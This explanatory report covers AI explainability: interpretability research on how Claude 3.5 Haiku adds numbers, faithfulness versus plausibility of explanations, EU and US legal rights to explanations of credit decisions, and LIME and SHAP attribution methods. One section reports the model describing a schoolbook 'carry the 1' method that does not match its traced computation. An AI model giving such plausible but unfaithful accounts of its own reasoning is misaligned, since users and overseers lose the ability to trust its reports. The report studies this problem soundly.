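# Transparency and explainability of AI systems: what technical and natural-language explanations can and cannot deliver

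## What is an explanation of an AI system, and at what levels can it be given?

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system behaves as it does, and it can be given at two levels. An engineer can show how the system computed an output, in terms of the numbers inside it. A person or the system itself can also say in ordinary words why the system produced that output, much as a bank clerk explains a refused loan. The two accounts can conflict for the same output, even when it is only the sum of two small numbers.

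### What a trained model consists of

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, and anyone who can read the list can in principle work out why the program did what it did. Most current AI uses deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard description of a *neural network*: it consists of simple processing units ("neurons") in successive layers, and each connection between units has a strength, its *weight*. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The weights make up most of a model's *parameters*, the numbers set during training, and nobody chooses their individual values.

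A *language model* is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as *tokens* (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces its answer one token at a time. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has two main components. Some layers process information at each token's position, and others, the attention layers, move information between positions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe these components in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, released in October 2024. At any one layer and position, the model's internal state is a list of numbers called an *activation*. The model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed once training ends, but it computes new activations for every text.

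The product that people use is also more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful content. If the filter blocked an answer, even a full understanding of the model that produced it would not explain why the user never saw it.

### Why having every number is not enough

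A developer can print out every parameter of a model and record every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that this is a complete description of the network but deny that having it means understanding the network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

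Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books. Any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising images is more like Go than like tic-tac-toe, because it depends mostly on knowing many particular facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them, but no shorter principle yields these facts. A description short enough to understand would have to omit most such facts, and would then no longer describe a working network.

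This argument counts against a short account of everything a network does. It is much weaker against a short account of one thing the network does, such as adding, because arithmetic is highly compressible. Lillicrap and Kording also leave open that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Still, the argument does seem to imply that any explanation of a large model that a person can understand will leave something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats explanations as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of a model's inner workings. Omission alone is therefore no objection to an explanation, provided that what it includes is true and sufficient for its purpose.

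### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

None of these three words has a settled meaning. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions of "transparency" from different fields, ranging from the disclosure of how a firm collects data to the information that others need to reproduce a system's performance. They argue that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses a far stricter definition, under which a model is transparent if its internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, no large neural network meets that standard.

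Official usage is looser. Under *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* of the OECD's intergovernmental AI principles, transparency includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and helping them understand how developers build, train and deploy it. It does not generally require publishing source code or datasets. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it.

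*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system's data, design, tests, limits, use and individual outputs. *Explainability* is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs or behaviour in a form that a given person can understand. An output may therefore be explainable to an engineer but not to a patient. Transparency also doesn't guarantee explainability, since a company could publish every weight of a model whose outputs nobody can account for.

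A *technical explanation* describes how a model computes an output in terms of the model's inputs, parameters or internal states. A *natural-language explanation* describes in ordinary words why a system produced an output, and may be written by a person or an AI system.

"Interpretability" has the least settled meaning of these terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software, uses it interchangeably with "explainability", while others treat it as one variety of transparency. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concentrates on *mechanistic* interpretability, which analyses the internal representations and mechanisms that turn a model's inputs into outputs. Such analysis differs from testing which outputs a model produces or scoring which inputs mattered. It is clearest to reserve "interpretability"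 for this research into models' internals and to use "explainability" for the wider aim.

### One sum at both levels

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced part of the computation behind its answer, 95. Their tool, the attribution graph, captures the computation incompletely. It describes the computation in terms of *features*. A feature is a direction in activation space (a particular pattern across the numbers in an activation) that appears to represent a recognisable concept.

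The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out only the final digit. The model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, as many people memorise single-digit sums. It then combined the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

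The researchers also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. They also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features active, so the mismatch can't be explained by the model switching methods when the question was phrased differently.

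The model's reply is correct arithmetic and proves that the answer is 95, but it does not accurately describe how the model reached it. The description is partly right. Looking up 6 and 9 to get a final 5 resembles the "ones" step, but nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's plain-language companion to the study, suggests a likely reason. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such hints, and developed its own strategies. Nothing obvious in this kind of training forces the explanation to match the strategy. Calling the reply a lie would be misleading, because a liar knows the truth, and the researchers infer that the model has no insight into its own method.

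This one sum shows that a fluent, correct-sounding explanation can misdescribe a model's computation, so the text alone does not reveal whether it is true of the model. It does not show how often such explanations are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as successes of a technique that gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may also add differently. The experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggest that language models handle each digit position in a largely separate circuit and probably process carries elsewhere. Those in *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggest that Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, works out the column sums and the carries at the same time. If that is right, the same explanation, "I carried the 1", might be closer to the truth for Qwen3-4B than for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

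### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The two diverge in the addition example. An explanation can have both properties, only one of them, or neither.

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the explanation is that it got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. | A complete record of every calculation behind the 95, which no reader could follow. |
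| **Unfaithful** | Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply that it carried the 1. | A display that marks random punctuation as the reason for an answer. |

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may do the most damage, because an implausible one would at least make its reader suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program made the prediction.

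Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be tested by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also do not accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a display highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking displays and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model. Sun calls this kind of usefulness *utility* and treats it as a third dimension of quality, alongside the other two.

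Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's process, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic will find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. This seems right, but almost any method could be called faithful to some degree, so the claim is informative only if researchers state the degree and how they measured it. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact measures for the field to develop.

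### Intervention as the basic check

If readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, the basic check is an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal state and observing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

In the Dallas example, if the model really goes through an intermediate "Texas" step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. If the answer stayed at Austin, that would count against the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to Sacramento.

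They tested the addition mechanism in a similar way in an unexpected context. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a journal citation. The volume number was 36 and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, which add up to 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year became 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

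Comparing two systems' outputs may not show whether they reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without defending it, and the sum makes it hard to believe, because a pocket calculator, a schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku all answer 95 but work it out differently.

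A check is also worthless if no explanation could fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this condition and cites explanation methods that give the same output even after researchers have randomised the model's weights, so that output cannot show what the model learned. A technical explanation is therefore not necessarily faithful. An explanation in ordinary words can be, such as a plain-English description of the two paths behind 36 + 59. But a sentence like "I carried the 1" doesn't identify a particular internal state that a researcher could change, so someone has to turn it into a definite prediction before it can be tested.

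Passing the check supports an explanation but does not show that it is complete. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found a "shortcut" alongside the two-step route. In another case, they had to push features well beyond their normal strength before the output changed in interesting ways. They took this as a sign that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

### One output, general behaviour and facts about development

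Explaining how the model adds in general requires much more evidence than explaining why it answered 95 to this question. To support their general claim, Lindsey and colleagues recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in financial tables and astronomical measurements as well as in citations. Even so, they describe their case studies only as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. Someone who uses the explanation of one loan refusal to conclude how a lender's software treats all its applicants is also generalizing, but from far less evidence.

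Disclosing how developers built a system is another form of transparency. Mei and colleagues sort work on transparency by whether it concerns data, systems or outputs. For data, the people who compile a dataset can publish a datasheet that records how they produced it and what it is for. For systems, developers can publish a model card, a short statement of a model's intended uses and limits. Documenting where data came from requires honest record-keeping but no insight into the model's weights, and an outsider would check the documentation against the records rather than by intervening on the model. Stating a model's limits is harder, because even experts often do not know how it produces its outputs.

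Such facts can matter more to the public than any account of a single answer, but neither can replace the other. For example, a reader could not learn about the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 from a full list of its training texts, or find out whose texts Anthropic had used from a perfect account of those paths.

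## Who needs explanations, and what does each audience need them for?

Whether someone needs an explanation of one output or facts about the whole system depends on what they intend to do next. Chen, in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a February 2024 meeting of regulators, practitioners and academics in Singapore, gives the example of Alice, who applies for a loan at a bank that uses AI to evaluate applications. The bank refuses her without saying why. To compare what different audiences need to know about this refusal, suppose that Alice has lived at the same address for six years, but her file leaves this blank, and the software treats a blank as zero months. It would have recommended the loan if the file had shown two years or more.

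### Five audiences for one refusal

A developer debugging the system wants to know where the computation went wrong and what to change, and only a technical explanation can provide that. In Alice's case, it might be a list of *attributions*, scores for how much each input variable contributed to the output. The developer sees a large negative score beside "months at address", notices that the value is zero, and recognises a missing entry. The explanation has succeeded if the repaired software handles empty boxes sensibly and still treats everyone else's file correctly.

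The same list would be almost useless to Alice, because it might contain dozens of variables under internal names, with scores in units that mean nothing outside the bank. Chen's report makes the same point about sending applicants a model's parameters. Mei and colleagues consider attributions useful to experts but of "dubious honesty" when companies show them to end users, because the scores do not establish what caused what and can persuade people to trust a system that does not deserve it.

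Auditors and regulators need to check whether the system works lawfully for everyone it assesses, without taking the company's word for it. Suppose the bank tells Alice, truthfully, that her time at her address decided the matter. That is a good answer for her, but an auditor also needs to know how many other files had an empty box, and whether the gap was more common among, say, people who had recently moved to the country. Chen distinguishes a *local* explanation, which concerns one case, from a *global* one, which concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The auditor needs the global kind, along with records of where the data came from and test results for different groups of applicants. Even ten thousand local explanations would not be enough unless someone also analysed them for patterns.

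A professional who gets advice from a system has to decide each time whether to follow it. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the loan officer's screen shows "refuse: less than one month at current address" and Alice's six-year-old tenancy agreement is on the desk, the officer can overrule the software. A natural-language explanation helps here because the officer has information that the software lacks.

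It is less obvious that professionals need to know how a system works. Chen's report points out that doctors prescribed aspirin correctly for a very long time without fully understanding its mechanism, and that patients need to know the dosage and precautions rather than how the drug works. A doctor might likewise use a diagnostic system well by knowing which patients it tends to fail on. But that kind of knowledge would not have helped Alice. If software is wrong about five applicants in 100, the officer can't tell from its overall record which five. Professionals therefore seem to need both the record and some explanation of the case in front of them.

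People affected by a decision want to know why it went against them and what they can do about it. They need an explanation in ordinary words that names facts they can check. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to be different. If the bank told Alice, "With two years at your address, we would have approved the loan", she would see at once that its file is wrong. If she really had moved in last month, she would have nothing to contest, but she would learn how long to wait. A person refused because of her ethnicity cannot change the reason but has strong grounds to contest it. An explanation can therefore help someone challenge a decision or plan what to do next, and some explanations help with only one of these.

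Ordinary chatbot users, who are mostly not subject to any decision, want to know whether an answer is right and whether to act on it. A source they can open would often settle that, while an account of the model's computation rarely would. Suppose Alice pastes her refusal letter into a general-purpose chatbot and asks why the bank turned her down. The chatbot can't explain this refusal because it has no access to the bank's software or to her file. It can only list common reasons for refusal, though its answer may well read better than the bank's. An explanation succeeds here if Alice knows what the answer is based on and checks it when a mistake would be serious. According to Chen's report, some users put convenience first and may not value detailed explanations.

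| Audience | Question | What can answer it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Where did the computation go wrong, and what should we change? | A technical explanation | The repair works and breaks nothing else |
| Auditors and regulators | Does the system work lawfully for everyone? | Records, test results and technical access to the whole system | A verdict that does not depend on the company's word |
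| Professionals | Should I follow this advice in this case? | A natural-language explanation in the terms of their field, and the system's record on similar cases | Appropriate reliance |
| People affected | Why did this happen to me, and what can I do? | A natural-language explanation that names facts they can check | They can correct, contest or plan |
| Chatbot users | Can I rely on this answer? | Notice that it comes from an AI system, the system's known limits, and sources | They know when to check, and can |

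### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, Alice's strongest claim comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

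For years lawyers disagreed about what that phrase requires. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like Alice's. A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

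The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company still owes an explanation when its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, describes the test as whether the person can understand which of her data the company used and how.

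In this report's terms, the word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, alongside intelligibility. A reassuring but false account of equal weighting would fail even if CK found it perfectly clear, though she might not be able to tell that it was false. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not require such a package, but it did hold that the company must explain the gap between the score it sent her and the profile behind the refusal.

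Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that its method was protected as a trade secret. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court rejected this blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This division of labour seems sensible because it lets someone with technical help compare the explanation with the system, while the applicant receives the short version. But it works only if the authority has the staff and expertise to make the comparison.

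The right is also limited to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes how an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, loosened this limit by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Alice would probably still not be covered if the loan officer really weighed her case and took the bank's score as one consideration among several.

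### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act could fill this gap. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Alice could not invoke Article 13, because this duty is owed to the bank and its loan officer.

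Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by a decision to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so Alice could still ask for an explanation if a loan officer was involved.

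In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, places creditworthiness assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. So a loan officer must wait until December 2027 for the instructions that Article 13 requires, and a doctor who uses an AI medical device must wait until August 2028.

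The Omnibus did not change the starting date of Article 86. The amended timetable, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces it, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The right to an explanation is therefore already in force on paper, as of the date that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer protection, had given consumers before the change.

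In practice, Article 86 may bind almost nobody yet, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027. In addition, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Every credit-scoring system in use today entered service before December 2027, so a bank could argue that the Act, including Article 86, does not yet apply to its system. The counterargument is that legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 would have listed it among the delayed provisions, and that anyone can already read Annex III to see which uses it covers. The bank's reading seems to fit the wording of Article 111 better, but this is an inference from the text, not a ruling.

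The exemption for older systems may outlast the delay. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that once a company has lawfully marketed one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it may keep selling units of that type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a critique by a civil-society organisation, warns that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but systems meant for a private bank have no such final date.

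Even when it takes effect, Article 86 will cover only what other EU law does not already provide, so it will not apply where the GDPR right does. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may be limited for this reason and because the right is confined to high-risk systems. That seems right for fully automated refusals. But Article 86 would add something for decisions in which a person takes part, which may well include most of the decisions that matter, though its start is in doubt.

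### American notices for refused credit

American law took a different route much earlier. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they may ask for the reasons. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender must give the principal reasons it actually relied on, even if an applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

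The notices can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. That would be enough for Alice to suspect a mistake, because she knows she has lived in one place for six years. An applicant who had been at her address for eighteen months would learn which factor mattered, but not that she should try again in six months. The European suggestion of telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result would help the second applicant more.

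### Disclosure without explanation

Companies can comply with many transparency rules without explaining any output. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes an AI Act duty, in effect since 2 August 2026, for chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users who read such a notice still don't learn why the system gave a particular answer.

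Model cards offer much more, and system cards extend the idea to a whole product, including its safeguards and safety test results. Both can help an auditor, or a bank that is choosing software. A card might state that the model performs poorly on incomplete files, which would warn the bank, but Alice could not learn from it that her own file was incomplete. Mei and colleagues add that requiring companies to disclose information does not ensure that it is useful or that readers can understand it. Too little information may leave people dissatisfied, while too much may overload them and lower their trust.

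Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the best-known measure of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they make public about training data, computing power, risks, use and other matters. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) reports that it then fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

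The fall is probably not all due to growing secrecy. The 2025 edition revised the indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the averages are not directly comparable. Still, the typical developer discloses well under half of the information the index covers, so the field cannot be called open. The index also measures only transparency, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that anyone can say why an IBM model gave a particular answer.

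### Is an explanation owed as a matter of right?

The law gives people explanations mainly to serve other ends. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, for example, the Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a broader moral justification. She argues that people have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them and to advance those interests within an institution. Banks, employers and public agencies hold power over people who often cannot avoid dealing with them. To look after themselves, people need to know the rules by which these institutions decide, so that they can plan ahead and hold someone accountable afterwards.

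If this is right, a refusal letter is not enough. People need to know the rules before they apply in order to plan ahead, so the bank would owe an explanation of its rules even to people it has never refused. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that some networks have no description that is both short and accurate, an institution that uses such a network may be unable to state its rules. A defender of the right could conclude that institutions should not use such systems for decisions of this kind. But Chen's report warns that a strict explainability requirement could confine high-risk uses to simpler models, which are often less accurate, and inaccurate decisions also wrong people.

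Critics reply that people who have suffered a bad decision need it put right, and that explanations are a poor way to achieve this. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to explanation. They favour measures that do not depend on each person's initiative, such as assessing a system's impact in advance and certifying it. Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), doubts that automated systems can supply the kind of explanation that the moral arguments for such a right call for, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes.

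CK's case, over a contract worth €10 a month, lends the critics some support. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to do so because it considered that the company had already done enough. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, and it only interpreted the law and sent the case back to Vienna, so CK was still waiting for an explanation more than five years after winning.

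Redress may still require explanation. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC treats the two as successive steps: a person first asks for an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complains to the authorities. BEUC also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that the content of other rights often determines what transparency must provide. For example, a person can't use a right to correct errors without seeing the errors, or a right against discrimination without seeing which factors the decision used. This framing seems the most useful because it makes the necessary explanation depend on the remedy.

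Alice needs someone to review her file again, and a conscientious officer could do that without explaining anything about the software. But she would have to know that a review was worth requesting, and it would go faster if she knew to bring her tenancy agreement. Her explanation doesn't help the other applicants with empty boxes, most of whom will never ask. They depend on an auditor who can see all the files and a developer who can repair the software.

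## Can an output be traced to the inputs that produced it?

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate attributions like those that led a developer to the blank in Alice's file. Many of these methods change the model's inputs and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings. The resulting scores can expose serious faults in a model, but they often don't show what would happen if one input changed, even though many readers assume they do.

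The problem appears even in a toy lending model that takes two inputs, income and missed payments, and returns an approval score between 0 and 1.

| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **High income** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Low income** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.4. Ben, who has a high income and one missed payment, scores 0.1, which is lower than a low earner with the same record. Models do learn odd patterns like this from past data.

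### Counterfactual explanations

This model is small enough that the table shows the effect of each change. Without the missed payment, Ben would have scored 0.9. With a low income and the same missed payment, he would have scored 0.3, three times his actual score. If the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more, only the first change reverses the refusal, so the counterfactual explanation is "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan."

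A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the changed file and look at the score. That makes it attractive for refusal letters. But a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible files, so software has to search for a small change that reverses the decision. It may find several, and somebody at the bank then chooses which one Ben sees. A true counterfactual may also be useless as advice. Ben cannot undo a missed payment, and if its threshold were 0.3, the bank could truthfully tell him that it would have approved the loan if he had earned less.

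Nor does a counterfactual say how much each input contributed to the 0.1. Attribution methods are meant to fill that gap.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

A model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its verdict on one post, LIME works as follows:

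1. It lists the words in the post, each of which can be present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the post by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original post.
5. It fits a simple formula to these scores, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and keeps only a handful of words so that a person can read the result.

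LIME fits a formula $g$ by minimising $\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2$, where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the altered copy $z$ and $\pi(z)$ is that copy's weight. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

LIME revealed a fault in the newsgroup classifier. The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanations attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about religion and atheism, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

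Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The study had no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations, but the change is large.

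To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is a good test because it compares the explanation with a known truth, but the models were simple, and LIME has the most trouble with more complex ones. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even for inputs similar to the one being explained, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

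Ben's loan is such a case. Suppose a stripped-down LIME fits its formula to all four kinds of applicant with equal weight. In that formula, a high income adds 0.2 and a missed payment subtracts 0.4. If LIME instead ignores the applicant who differs from Ben in both respects, because that applicant is further away, a high income *subtracts* 0.2 and a missed payment subtracts 0.8. So whether income helped or hurt Ben depends on how large a neighbourhood the method uses. A careful user would at least notice that the first formula fits poorly, since it predicts 0.3 for Ben instead of 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the fit with the explanation.

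### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's inventors had chosen its weights by rule of thumb. They turned to a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In their method, SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The share of input $i$ is

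$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any set of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The term $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known, so the bracket is how much the expected score changes when input $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

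Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Someone who knows nothing about Ben expects the average, 0.4. Someone who knows only that his income is high expects (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and someone who knows only about the missed payment expects (0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.2. Anyone who knows both facts expects 0.1.

| Order of learning | Change due to income | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
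| Income, then missed payment | 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Missed payment, then income | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0** | **−0.3** |

The two values add up to −0.3, the gap between Ben's 0.1 and the average of 0.4. The zero for income means that learning Ben's income raises the expected score in one order by as much as it lowers it in the other. The model still uses income, and Ben's score would triple if his income changed. Removing the missed payment, whose value is −0.3, would raise his score by 0.8, not 0.3.

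A low earner with a missed payment also gets a Shapley value of exactly zero for income. But if her income changed, her score would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, while Ben's would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Nobody could distinguish these two cases using only the Shapley value for income.

The zero also depends on the comparison group. Income would get +0.2 if the bank compared Ben only with low earners who have never missed a payment, −0.2 if it compared him only with low earners who have missed one, and 0 if it compared him with high earners of either kind. The zero in the table is the average of these results.

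Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three sensible properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is a real advantage over rules of thumb, but the proof only covers ways of writing an output as a sum. No pair of separate scores can express the important fact about Ben's refusal, which is that the model penalises a missed payment only when income is high.

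Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because the number of sets $S$ doubles with each added input. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from samples, using a version of LIME's fitting procedure with different weights.

### When methods disagree

Ben's income has now received scores of +0.2, 0 and −0.2, each correctly calculated. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods, and 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

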